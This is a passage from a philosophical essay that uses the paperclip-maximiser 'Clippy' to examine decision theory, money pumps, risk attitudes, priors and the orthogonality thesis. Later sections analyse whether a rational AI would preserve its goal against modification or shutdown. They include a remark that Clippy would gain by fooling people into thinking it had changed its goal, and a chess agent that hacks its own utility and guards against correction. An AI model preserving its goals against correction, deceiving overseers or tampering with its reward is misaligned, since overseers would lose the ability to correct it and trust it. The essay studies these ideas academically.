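| Take the 400 | 1,000 or 400, equally likely | 400 + 0.25 × 600 = 550 |
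| Toss again | 1,000 (three chances in four) or 0 | 0.5625 × 1,000 = 562.5 |

So it would rather toss again. But if the first toss comes up tails, it faces the original choice and prefers the 400. If it can foresee this, it will give 10 clips in advance to anyone who will force it to toss again, because 552.5 is still more than 550. If it had tossed again without being forced, it would have had 10 more clips however the coins landed.

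This looks like a clear failure for an agent that wants paperclips. Thoma discusses a similar agent called Frieda, who has Allais's preferences, and argues that our verdict on her depends on what we count as her ends. If Frieda cares about the gambles themselves and not just about what she wins, then she takes the gamble she likes best at each point, and we can't show that she is irrational. But on this view we can show very few choices to be irrational. For example, someone with a strong enough desire for security might choose a certain payoff over a gamble whose every possible payoff is better.

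Or perhaps Frieda cares only about what she ends up with. Clippy is like this by definition, so its preference for a safe 400 isn't one of its ends. Thoma agrees that paying the 10 clips is then a real mistake, but Clippy can avoid it without adopting the axioms. It could refuse to pay and, after tails, either toss again, even though it would by then prefer the 400, or take the 400. If an agent that wants only paperclips may choose either option after tails, it does nothing wrong by going against its preference. Thoma concludes that obeying independence is one good way to avoid the loss, but not the only one.

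Sticking to a plan in this way conflicts with an assumption behind many money pumps, that only the parts of a decision still ahead of the agent matter. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an online forum, asks why anyone should accept this, since an agent could remember its plan and consider where the whole series of trades will leave it. The assumption has some appeal, because once the coin has landed tails, the 1,000 clips on heads are no longer possible. It is odd to let them influence the next choice, though the goal of maximising clips doesn't rule this out.

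Another difficulty is that an applicant who could foresee all the dean's offers might refuse the first. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) present a pump designed to work on agents who look ahead. These agents reason backwards from the last choice, and the pump avoids the awkward assumption that they would still trust their own rationality after acting irrationally. Even if the pump works, not everyone accepts that it shows cyclic preferences are irrational. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, reports that Chrisoula Andreou agrees that rational agents don't foreseeably end up with results that are clearly bad by their own standards, but thinks they may still have cyclic preferences.

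*There are no coherence theorems* says that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem, but the conclusion of a money-pump argument isn't, because it needs further assumptions about how agents choose over time. It also says that philosophers usually conclude that agents *ought* to satisfy the axioms, whereas people in AI safety tend to conclude that advanced AI systems *will* satisfy them. For Clippy, the second conclusion is the more modest one. Even if Clippy's goal doesn't require the independence axiom, it would have a motive to change how it chooses if it kept losing clips to money pumps.

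### Accuracy and the long run

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory*, defends the orthodox theory against Buchak's. One of his arguments treats the value an agent gives an option as an estimate of what the option will yield. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, illustrates this argument with two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 on heads and the other 100 on tails. An ordinary maximiser values each bet at 50, while a cautious agent with r(p) = p² values each at 25. One bet will pay 100 and the other nothing. If we measure error by squaring the distance from the truth, the ordinary maximiser's errors add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, and the cautious agent's to 5,625 + 625 = 6,250. The cautious agent's estimates are therefore worse overall however the coin lands.

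Buchak points out that this doesn't show that the cautious agent will *choose* an option that is certain to do worse. The result also depends on squaring the errors, which penalises large ones heavily. If we add up the errors without squaring them, both agents are off by 100. A defender of the cautious agent can also deny that 25 was an estimate of the payoff. It may only be the guaranteed amount the agent would accept in place of the bet.

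Oddly, though, the cautious agent values each bet at 25 but would value the two together at 100, since one of them is bound to win. For such an agent, the value of a gamble depends on what other gambles it has. This matters a great deal to an agent that makes as many choices as Clippy.

The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets because he would then almost certainly make money. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series must also refuse the series. On Buchak's theory, both of the colleague's choices can be rational. If r(p) = p² and each dollar is worth the same to him, one bet is worth −$25, but three or more taken together have a positive value.

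Clippy's choice works the same way. If someone offers it the choice between 400 clips and the coin toss a hundred times, it can take the 400 every time and have 40,000 clips for certain, or it can toss every time and expect 50,000. If it tosses, it has only about a 2 per cent chance of ending up with fewer than 40,000. The third Clippy, which refused a single toss, values a hundred of them together at about 47,200 clips. It would prefer to toss even if it were choosing for just eight offers at once, because it values eight tosses together at about 3,214 clips, slightly more than the 3,200 it could have for certain.

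Thoma argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that Buchak's theory can't justify the everyday caution it was meant to explain. Any small gamble is one of a great many in our lives, and as the number of similar gambles grows, the risk-weighted value of each one approaches its expected utility. An agent that plans over its whole life and sticks to its plans will therefore treat small risks almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser does. Buchak's defenders could reply that agents may consider their choices one at a time, or needn't stick to their plans. But then the same attitude to risk could lead to almost any pattern of choices, so it would give the agent very little guidance about what to do.

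This argument for the orthodox theory is better than it may seem from Thoma's other paper, in which she denies that instrumental rationality requires independence. A Clippy that runs factories for a thousand years will face millions of small, roughly independent risks, and it could expect to lose many clips by being cautious about each one. Its desire for clips gives it a good reason to treat these risks much as the first Clippy would.

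But the argument doesn't apply to risks that are too large to average out. Suppose Clippy can keep its present factories, which will make 400 billion clips, or stake everything on a plan that is equally likely to make 1,000 billion or to get it shut down for ever. It will face this choice only once, and the smaller gambles in the rest of its life can't make up for losing. The three Clippies may again disagree, although they all have the same goal.

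### Maurice's holiday

Pettigrew also argues that expected utility theory can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory can, if we describe the outcomes in more detail. The cautious Clippy would then distinguish being given 1,000 clips from winning 1,000 clips in a toss it might have lost. If it values the first at 1,000 and the second at 500, the expected utility of the toss is 250, and it can refuse the toss without breaking any axiom.

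Buchak objects that the new utilities mix two different attitudes. In one of her examples, the method assigns 2.4 to the best outcome and 5.1 to the worst, although the agent would prefer the best outcome if it were certain of getting it. A simpler objection applies to Clippy. The clips it wins in a toss are the same as any other clips, so if it values them half as much, it cares about something besides the number of clips, and the redescription has kept the axioms satisfied by changing the goal.

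John Broome saw a general problem in manoeuvres of this kind in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He calls someone a Humean if she believes that no preference is irrational taken on its own. An extreme Humean believes only this, while a moderate Humean also believes that some *combinations* of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most defenders of Clippy are moderate Humeans, because they won't criticise a preference for paperclips over people but expect Clippy's preferences to be consistent.

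Broome's example is a holidaymaker called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and staying at home, Maurice stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to go in a circle, yet he has a sensible explanation for each.

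The natural reply is that Maurice has four options in mind, not three. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is comfortable, but staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly. He ranks the first highest and the second lowest, with Rome and mountaineering in between, so his preferences are not circular.

But the same trick works for any agent. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", then put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom. If we may always do this, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity. The axiom is then empty for much the same reason as the rock's utility function, which gave the top score to whatever the rock did.

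Money pumps alone can't solve this problem. Like the airline passenger who wanted the trip, the job applicant might say that she enjoyed her tour of the contracts and was happy to pay $60 for it. To call her irrational, we have to say that the tour wasn't worth caring about.

Broome thinks we do have to say this sort of thing. In his view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Otherwise, rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. Cowardice might justify Maurice's preference, but the mere fact that another option was available wouldn't. This is a judgement about what is worth caring about, which a moderate Humean isn't supposed to make. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme Humean, who puts no limits on practical preferences, or stop being a Humean.

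It is hard to say which differences pass Broome's test. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We seem to need to know whether feeling silly justifies a preference, as cowardice might, before we can tell whether Maurice is being inconsistent.

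### A Humean reply

James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate position in *Rational Preference* (1996). He noticed that once we split Maurice's options, transitivity has consequences for comparisons that Maurice could never face in practice. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, and he prefers staying at home to Rome when those are his alternatives. He should therefore prefer staying at home *when the alternative is Rome* to mountaineering. He can never make this choice, because if mountaineering is available, the alternative to staying at home isn't Rome. But he can imagine staying at home without cowardice and ask whether he would like that better than climbing. If he wouldn't, or if he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular and doesn't care what the alternatives are, his preferences are irrational. This test doesn't require anyone else to decide what Maurice should care about.

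Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that Dreier's question can pick out the wrong comparison. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for her the relevant comparison is between Rome and home, because she gets homesick in Italy if she knows she could have stayed behind. She loves skiing and would rather be in the mountains than at home, whatever the alternative to home was. She therefore fails the test we set for Maurice, although her choices make just as much sense as his. Dreier could test every comparison of this kind, but Mamou thinks it is implausible to expect an agent to check them all. Mamou proposes instead that a description must include everything that matters to the agent before decision theory applies to it. The agent's concerns then determine how to divide up the outcomes, and a separate theory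 has to explain what makes a description good.

Filipović doubts that either reply excludes enough. He describes an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Herb can pass Dreier's test by having the right imaginary preferences, and he can satisfy Mamou by insisting that the alternatives matter to him. Filipović suggests we stop splitting outcomes to save the axioms and accept that transitivity is required in some kinds of decision but not in others.

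But if a higher return is Herb's only objective, it makes no difference whether Volkswagen was on offer, and he is choosing badly by his own standard. If he does care what else was on offer, he has a second objective. We can say this without judging whether that objective is sensible.

The same reply works for Clippy, and better than it does for most people. Clippy cares only about the number of clips, so its goal requires it to be indifferent between two outcomes with the same number, whatever the alternatives were and however it got the clips. Broome thought a Humean couldn't require this kind of indifference, but here it comes from the agent's own end, not from an outside standard of what is worth caring about. If Clippy had cyclic preferences over outcomes with known numbers of clips, it would be making a mistake, and we can say so without deciding whether it is right to care only about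 clips.

This reply requires us to know Clippy's goal independently of the choices we are judging. If we infer its goal from its choices alone, we can always defend Clippy as rational when its choices go in a circle, by supposing that it has some extra interest in the alternatives.

### Where Clippy's beliefs start

Even if Clippy cares only about the number of paperclips, and always takes the option with the highest expected number, it has to start from some probabilities. Evidence can change these starting probabilities, but it can't supply them. Bayesians call them *prior* probabilities, or priors.

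Two Clippies must choose between machines A and B. The first starts out 60 per cent sure that A is the good machine, so it would run A. The second starts out only 30 per cent sure, so it would run B. They couldn't settle the matter by asking which prior would lead to more paperclips, because each would recommend its own. An agent that picks the act with the highest expected count can't expect, by its own probabilities, to do better by acting on someone else's.

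Shared evidence will often end the disagreement. Suppose both Clippies run a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the result favours A. Each multiplies its odds on A by four. The first becomes about 86 per cent sure of A and the second about 63 per cent, so both run A.

But evidence can't help us choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations. Suppose one hypothesis is that steel will keep behaving as it always has, and the other is that it will do so only until 2100 and then crumble to dust. No observation before 2100 will change how probable one is relative to the other. A Clippy whose prior strongly favours the second hypothesis will switch to plastic. Most of us would call that prior absurd, perhaps because it is needlessly complicated. But we wouldn't be criticising how much Clippy wants paperclips, and wanting them more wouldn't correct its prior.

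So the goal doesn't settle the priors, and if rationality requires reasonable priors, it requires something that no goal provides. But a prior is a commitment about what is likely to be true, not an evaluative one about what is good or worth wanting, so a defender of Clippy can accept standards for priors without accepting any for goals. She can also keep the identity claim by letting both rationality and optimising depend on whatever priors the agent has, but then she must call the Clippy that fears for its steel perfectly rational.

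### What counts as a paperclip

Clippy also needs to know what it is counting. A kilogram of wire might make 1,000 ordinary paperclips, or a billion microscopic ones that couldn't hold two sheets of paper together. It matters how long they last, too. If Clippy can make 1,000 clips that rust away after a year or 400 that last for ten, the 1,000 are better if it wants the largest number in existence at one time, but the 400 are better if each clip counts for every year it exists, since they give 4,000 clip-years against 1,000.

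Decision theory doesn't settle these questions. As Mamou notes in discussing the philosopher Philip Pettit, it starts from an agent's attitudes to outcomes and doesn't determine what counts as an outcome. Clippy's goal will settle them if it is precise enough, for example if its designers specified a minimum size, a shape and a date for the final count.

Suppose the goal is only as precise as the English word "paperclip". Clippy can't settle what counts as a paperclip by choosing the definition that gives the highest count. That would always favour the loosest definition, and calling every scrap of bent wire a paperclip doesn't make any more paperclips, just as a hospital doesn't cure anyone by relaxing its definition of "cured". Someone has to decide which things are worth counting. If neither the goal nor the facts about wire settle this, the decision adds evaluative content of the kind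 that a defender of the identity claim wanted to avoid. One Clippy might make ordinary clips while another makes microscopic ones, and each would think the other had wasted the wire, even if neither had miscalculated.

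## Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Clippy has wanted paperclips in every example so far, however vaguely we define a paperclip. But an agent that can rewrite its own program may also be able to rewrite its goal. In the 2013 exchange, the defender thought a rational Clippy would choose to keep its goal, and the critic doubted it.

Suppose Clippy makes 10 clips a day and has ten days left to run. On the evening of day one, it can change its goal from paperclips to stamps. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100 clips. If it changes, it will stop at 10 and spend the other nine days making stamps.

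The three readings of instrumental rationality differ on whether this change is rational. If Clippy's utility is the number of clips, the change results in 90 fewer clips, so on the expected utility reading Clippy must not make it. The coherence reading seems to allow it, since giving up an end is one way to comply with the wide-scope requirement. The success reading can't be applied until we say which goal measures success, because by day ten the agent has done badly at making clips but perhaps very well at collecting stamps.

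### The argument for goal preservation

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will have certain basic drives, including one to preserve its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) summarise his reasoning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*: an agent wants its future self to work towards the same goal because this makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Bostrom makes the same argument under the name "goal-content integrity".

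On this argument, Clippy values its goal the way it values sharp cutters, so we can calculate how many clips keeping the goal is worth. If a virus is certain to turn Clippy into a stamp collector after day one, protection is worth up to 90 clips. If the virus has only a 10 per cent chance of working, protection is worth up to 9.

The argument covers only final goals. Clippy will drop the subgoal of buying steel as soon as plastic turns out to be better. Bostrom also thinks that for software agents, keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. If an exact copy of Clippy is running elsewhere and can take over the factory, switching Clippy off does little harm to its goal. But if Clippy survives with the goal of collecting stamps instead, it will stop making paperclips.

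According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that alters the function, provided it is intelligent enough to predict the change.

But an agent that wants to preserve its goal may still risk losing it. Suppose an upgrade would double Clippy's output to 20 clips a day for the remaining nine days, but had a 10 per cent chance of wiping out its goal. Clippy would expect to make 0.9 × 180 = 162 more clips with the upgrade, and 90 without it. It should therefore install the upgrade, and should refuse only if the risk is above 50 per cent.

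It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond Clippy. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered a superintelligent agent whose desires we pick at random, and found that it is somewhat more likely not to want its desires changed. But this is only a bias, meaning that the agent makes a choice more often than chance would predict. If it had ten options, a probability just above 10 per cent would count. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues more broadly that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence supports a version strong enough to show that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. These criticisms matter if we don't know what an agent wants, but we know that Clippy wants paperclips, and it would get fewer of them by becoming a stamp collector.

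### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends based on reasons). An ends-rational agent might keep a goal because the goal is worth having. But Omohundro and Bostrom want their argument to apply even to an agent with a pointless goal, so they must rely on means-rationality alone.

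In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. It is hard to find a time at which she went against a goal she had, because nobody was offering her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal when she refused it on Tuesday.

The same reasoning applies to Clippy:

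1. Means-rationality forbids an agent only to neglect required means to a goal that it has at the time.
2. On day one, Clippy has the goal of making paperclips, and it makes them.
3. From day two, Clippy makes no paperclips, but it no longer has the goal.
4. So Clippy never neglects required means to a goal that it has at the time.

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it, and so is usually rational. They claim only that an agent makes no instrumental mistake if it deliberately gives the goal up. They don't predict that Clippy would abandon paperclips. If its designers have locked the goal in place, Clippy will keep it, but not because rationality requires it to.

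Some of our resistance to this conclusion may come from thinking about people. We expect Gandhi to refuse a pill that would make him want to murder someone, but his belief that murder is wrong gives him a reason to refuse it whatever his goals are. Someone who gives up a cherished goal may also become less happy. Southan and colleagues consider an agent that might have no moral beliefs and no well-being to lose, so these reasons may not apply to it.

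### Marian and the button

The obvious objection is that Clippy makes its mistake earlier, on the evening of day one, when it still wants paperclips but does something that will prevent nearly all of them. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that you will lack the means you need later. For example, Clippy shouldn't throw away tomorrow's wire tonight. But they make an exception when what you will lack is the goal itself, because a failure caused by abandoning a goal can only happen once the agent no longer has that goal.

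A critic replied online with a simplified version of another of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She knows this but doesn't press the button.

The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps her goal. So she is rejecting a means she knows to be necessary. It doesn't matter that the wall remains unfinished only on day two, because means-irrationality consists in neglecting the means, not in failing to achieve the end. The woman who poured petrol into her glass failed to get what she wanted, but she wasn't irrational. Marian would be irrational even if a neighbour finished the wall for her.

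This seems right, and wills give another reason to doubt the exception. Suppose a woman wants her niece to inherit her house but never gets round to signing a will. Her plan fails only after her death, when she has no goals. She has still made a mistake, so a failure can't be excused just because it comes after the goal has gone. Southan and colleagues could reply that their exception doesn't cover her, because the means she neglected was signing the will, not keeping her goal. But they would then need another justification for the exception, since their point about when the failure happens applies to her too.

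The coherence reading offers a defence. Suppose Marian changes her mind about the wall and, in the same instant, stops intending to press the button. She never intends the wall to be blue without intending the means, so she has satisfied the wide-scope requirement. This defence works for someone who gives up a goal outright, but not if Marian goes on painting all afternoon, still intends the wall to be blue, and ignores the button at her last chance to press it. She then intends the end and believes that it requires her to intend now to press the button, but doesn't intend to press it.

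Clippy could presumably also satisfy the coherence requirement by dropping its goal instantly, but it is hard to see why it would. People change their minds out of boredom or because a friend persuades them, whereas Clippy chooses its acts, including any rewriting of its goal, by their effect on the number of paperclips.

Another critic of the timing problem made a similar point about what it is to have a goal. If you tell your boss that your goal is to finish a report, but you have no desire to finish it, you don't really have that goal. On this view, a goal comes with mechanisms that favour whatever will achieve it, and these mechanisms would stop the agent from deciding to abandon it. That is a good reason to expect Clippy to keep its goal. But because it is a fact about how Clippy works, it leaves open whether an agent that did drop its goal outright would be breaking a rule of rationality.

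### Present-value and future-value agents

We can make part of the disagreement more precise by asking which goal an agent uses to score the future. Let sₖ be what happens on day *k*, and let Vₖ be the function that the agent uses on day *k* to score what happens. On day one, a *present-value agent* tries to maximise

V₁(s₁) + V₁(s₂) + … + V₁(s₁₀)

It scores every day by the goal it has now. A *future-value agent* tries to maximise

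V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + … + V₁₀(s₁₀)

It scores each day by the goal it will have that day. If the agent is unsure what will happen, we replace these totals with their expected values.

Suppose Clippy could change its goal and then make 10 stamps a day. Each stamp would be worth 1 point under the new goal, just as each clip is worth 1 point under the present one. Clippy could also adopt an easy goal under which every day is worth 50 points, whatever happens.

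| | Keep paperclips | Switch to stamps | Switch to the easy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-value agent | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Future-value agent | 100 | 10 + 90 = 100 | 10 + 450 = 460 |

The present-value agent keeps its goal because it would get 100 clips by keeping it and only 10 by changing it. The future-value agent doesn't count the 90 lost clips, because it won't want them on the days when it isn't making them. It has no preference between clips and stamps and would gladly take the easy goal, so it will look for goals that are easy to satisfy.

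The future-value agent also needs a way to compare points from different goals. If a stamp counted for 2 points, switching to stamps would score 190, more than keeping the paperclip goal. But a utility function has no natural unit, so neither goal determines how many paperclips a stamp is worth.

Southan and colleagues don't have to say that a rational agent is a future-value agent, because their argument depends on whether the agent ever fails by a goal it has at the time, not on its total successes. Clippy never fails in this way, whether it keeps paperclips or changes to stamps. The disagreement about Ronya is of the same kind. Abandoning her goal leads to one failure if we judge Tuesday by the goal she had on Monday, but none if we judge it by the goals she has on Tuesday. Keeping the goal leads to none by either standard.

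But an agent that only avoided failures of this kind would be a strange optimiser, since it could give up all its goals on the first day, do nothing for ten days, and never fail in this way. So even if the timing problem shows that an agent can drop a goal and still be means-rational, it doesn't show that the agent would still be optimising for that goal.

Clippy is a present-value agent because it wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, whether or not it will still want them later. Parfit observed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, I may want to go swimming tonight, but only if I still feel like it then. Ronya's desire for cake is probably like this, which may be why her decision seems so harmless. A future-value agent's desires are all like this, so its real terminal goal, unlike Clippy's, is to satisfy whatever goals it has at the time.

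The standard formula for expected utility gives the same answer, since it scores every outcome with the utility function that the agent has when it chooses. But the argument for goal preservation works only if the goal is partly about the future, so not every agent that uses the formula will protect its goal. A myopic Clippy that wanted only to make as many clips as possible *today* would also judge tomorrow by its present goal, but that goal gives tomorrow's clips no value. It would agree to become a stamp collector tonight in return for one extra clip today.

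### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues studied these differences mathematically. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does, given everything that has happened so far. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's abilities by letting it make essentially any change to itself at any time.

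The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so a steady utility of *u* is worth *u*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*u*. Suppose a normal day of making clips has a utility of 0.5, and Clippy can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose also that it would stop making clips from the next day. Three kinds of agent would evaluate the replacement differently:

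| Agent | Which utility function scores the future? | Does it foresee that it will act differently? | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent is a future-value agent. Everitt and colleagues proved that adopting a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal by this agent's own standard. They illustrate the danger with an agent designed to play good chess, which enters its moves through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it enter a command setting its own utility to 1 permanently. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

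The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes it will keep following its present policy whatever it does to itself. It therefore sees no loss in replacing its utility function, and might do so by accident. This resembles the suggestion in the 2013 exchange that Clippy might not foresee which changes would make it lose its goal, although that Clippy at least knows about the danger.

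The realistic agent refuses the replacement because it foresees that it would then stop making clips. The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues is that every optimal policy for a realistic agent is "essentially non-modifying". The agent may still rewrite its program, for example to run faster, but its choices will remain just as good by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which leaves open the possibility that others do.

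These results support the defender of Clippy, because Clippy is a realistic agent if it understands how changing itself would affect what it does. But they don't solve the timing problem. The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent judges the future by its present utility function, so it can't show that an agent which does otherwise is irrational. The hedonistic agent does otherwise and is still a maximiser, though of a different total.

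The timing problem requires only that nothing forbids an agent from changing its goal. The result about hedonistic agents is related, and one reader suggested that the two were the same, but a hedonistic agent has a motive to change its goal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. So in the model, nobody can inspect Clippy's program and treat it differently because of its goal. If other agents can do that, Clippy may be able to make more paperclips by changing its goal.

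### When changing the goal serves the goal

Bostrom accepts that an agent may sometimes have good reason to change its final goals. One such case is a bargain. Suppose a merchant has enough wire for 1,000 clips and offers to hand it over now if Clippy promises to build him a shed next week, using steel that could otherwise make 300 clips. The deal would leave Clippy 700 clips better off. But once Clippy has the wire, it will do even better by breaking its promise and turning the steel into clips. The merchant expects this, so he refuses to trade.

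Clippy could solve the problem by adopting a second final goal of keeping its promises and letting the merchant check its program. It would then get the wire and build the shed. A present-value agent will approve of this change because it judges the result in clips, and the change yields 700 more. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their goals openly could do so to enforce deals with one another.

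The new goal is terminal. When the time comes, Clippy will build the shed even though breaking the promise would yield another 300 clips. This is consistent with the narrow claim that valuing something as a means doesn't add a second terminal goal. Clippy valued *having* the new goal as a means, and it had to rewrite itself to acquire that goal.

A Clippy that wants to keep its promises chooses well by its own standard when it builds the shed, unlike the Clippy that had to run the worse machine. It has therefore changed what it wants without making itself irrational.

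Threats can also make it worthwhile for an agent to change its goal. Suppose some people decide on the evening of day one to shut Clippy down unless it adopts the goal of dividing its time equally between clips and stamps. If it agrees, it will make 5 clips a day for nine days, a total of 45 rather than none. It would do better still to fool them into thinking it had changed and make 90. If they insist that it give up paperclips altogether, it will make no more clips whether it agrees or not, so its goal gives it no reason to prefer either option.

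Clippy might also change its goal to discourage threats. Suppose ten blackmailers a year each threaten to melt 1,000 clips unless Clippy hands over steel that would make 200. If it always gives in, it loses 2,000 clips a year. If it instead adopts the final goal of never giving in, and lets everyone see that it has, most blackmailers have nothing to gain by threatening it. Even if one a year carries out the threat anyway, Clippy loses only 1,000 clips a year. The danger, as with Parfit's islander who ignored threats, is that someone will carelessly make a much bigger threat.

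A less dramatic reason for an agent to change its goal is that a complicated goal takes up memory. Suppose Clippy's utility function includes a long clause about how to count clips made of gold, and storing it uses resources that could make 5 clips. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the clause will ever matter, and that it would then save Clippy from wasting 1,000 clips. Keeping the clause would save only 1 clip on average, which is less than the 5 Clippy could make without it, so Clippy should delete it.

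Bostrom also mentions agents with final goals about their own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. If Clippy valued caring only about paperclips as an end in itself, it might turn the merchant away and lose 700 clips. But Clippy as usually described has no such goal. If someone offered to build an automatic factory that would make a million paperclips in exchange for Clippy permanently ceasing to care about them, Clippy should accept unless it could make more by refusing.

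## Whether understanding more would change the goal

In each of these cases, Clippy decides whether to change its goal based on how many paperclips would result. But a very intelligent agent might instead change its goal because it has come to see that paperclips aren't worth making. The argument for goal preservation doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that Clippy will keep judging everything by the number of paperclips.

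Suppose a man has collected beer mats for thirty years without asking himself whether they are worth collecting. If he does ask, he may decide that they are. Even if he decides that they aren't, he may still go to a fair on Saturday and buy more. So for understanding to make Clippy give up paperclips, Clippy must be able to think about its goal, must judge it to be a poor one, and must change what it does as a result. Many arguments on the subject support one of these steps but assume another.

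### Bostrom's defence of orthogonality

Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. If he was right, Clippy could believe that paperclips are worthless and still want them just as much. This would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs, such as moral ones, do motivate whoever holds them, Clippy might want paperclips so strongly that this desire always outweighs them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. Bostrom also mentions an alien system in which nothing clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires.

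He gives a similar answer to people who believe in objective moral facts. Even if such facts exist and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, Clippy might plan impeccably but lack a faculty it needs to understand them fully.

These replies describe several ways the thesis could survive, but they don't show that any of them is really possible. Someone who thinks great intelligence inevitably brings moral understanding will deny that Clippy could be highly intelligent and lack that understanding.

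### Yudkowsky's constructive argument

In the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky argued more directly, by describing how to put a paperclip maximiser together. He started with three abilities:

1. predicting how many paperclips would result from each possible action
2. finding plans that would lead to unusually large numbers of paperclips
3. predicting which possible minds would be good at all of this, and searching for such minds

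These abilities only involve answering factual questions. For example, the plan that would produce the most paperclips is the same whether or not anyone wants paperclips. To become a paperclip maximiser, a system that can answer such questions only needs a connection that makes it carry out the best plan it finds. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who denies that a superintelligent Clippy is possible must claim that a superintelligence couldn't know the answers to these questions.

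The Arbital entry supports this with a story about rich aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to grow food. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations without being paid.

The entry distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that some possible agent optimises for paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted or defective, because its only difficulty is working out how to make paperclips. The strong form would be false if, for instance, Clippy could keep its goal only by having a blind spot that also made it a worse planner. People working for the aliens wouldn't need the blind spot, so they could outdo Clippy.

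Yudkowsky's machine, Clippy, could think about its goal. Which goals people consider worthwhile is a factual question, and the answer might help Clippy bargain with them. Clippy might even judge correctly that paperclips are worthless. But this wouldn't change what it does, because it chooses actions only by how many paperclips they lead to. One commenter compared Clippy to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which won't swerve to avoid someone's head.

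The argument doesn't show that Clippy has any reason to make paperclips. On the Arbital account, Clippy never considers whether a goal is justified when it rewrites its own program, so we learn from its choice only which programs lead to more clips. Someone who thinks reasons depend on value could therefore accept that Clippy is possible and still say that everything it does is pointless.

One of Pearce's defenders objected to an earlier step in the argument. Clippy can't know in advance which facts will be useful, so it has to understand the world broadly before looking for uses. The defender suggested that an agent with such a broad understanding wouldn't keep such a narrow interest. This may well explain why Clippy would read moral philosophy, but it doesn't explain how the philosophy would come to control its actions, since a bookmaker can know everything about football and still care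 only about his profits.

### Possible and likely Clippies

The same commenter pointed out that a superintelligence would have to go on learning indefinitely without changing its values even by accident. If designers have to build in special protection against such changes, Clippy may be possible but far from typical, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument. Bostrom also notes that his thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal we like.

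*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often defend the claim that hostile AI is possible and then write as if they had shown it to be likely. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, but this is extremely unlikely.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that Clippy is logically possible but argues that competition among self-improving agents would systematically favour those whose goals directly involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open. If so, such agents would tend to end up pursuing intelligence itself rather than paperclips or human morality.

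A defender of Clippy can answer that Clippy would seek intelligence as a means, just as it seeks evidence, and would fall behind only when it started spending resources on clips. Even if Clippy lost to its competitors for this reason, it wouldn't have learned that paperclips are worthless.

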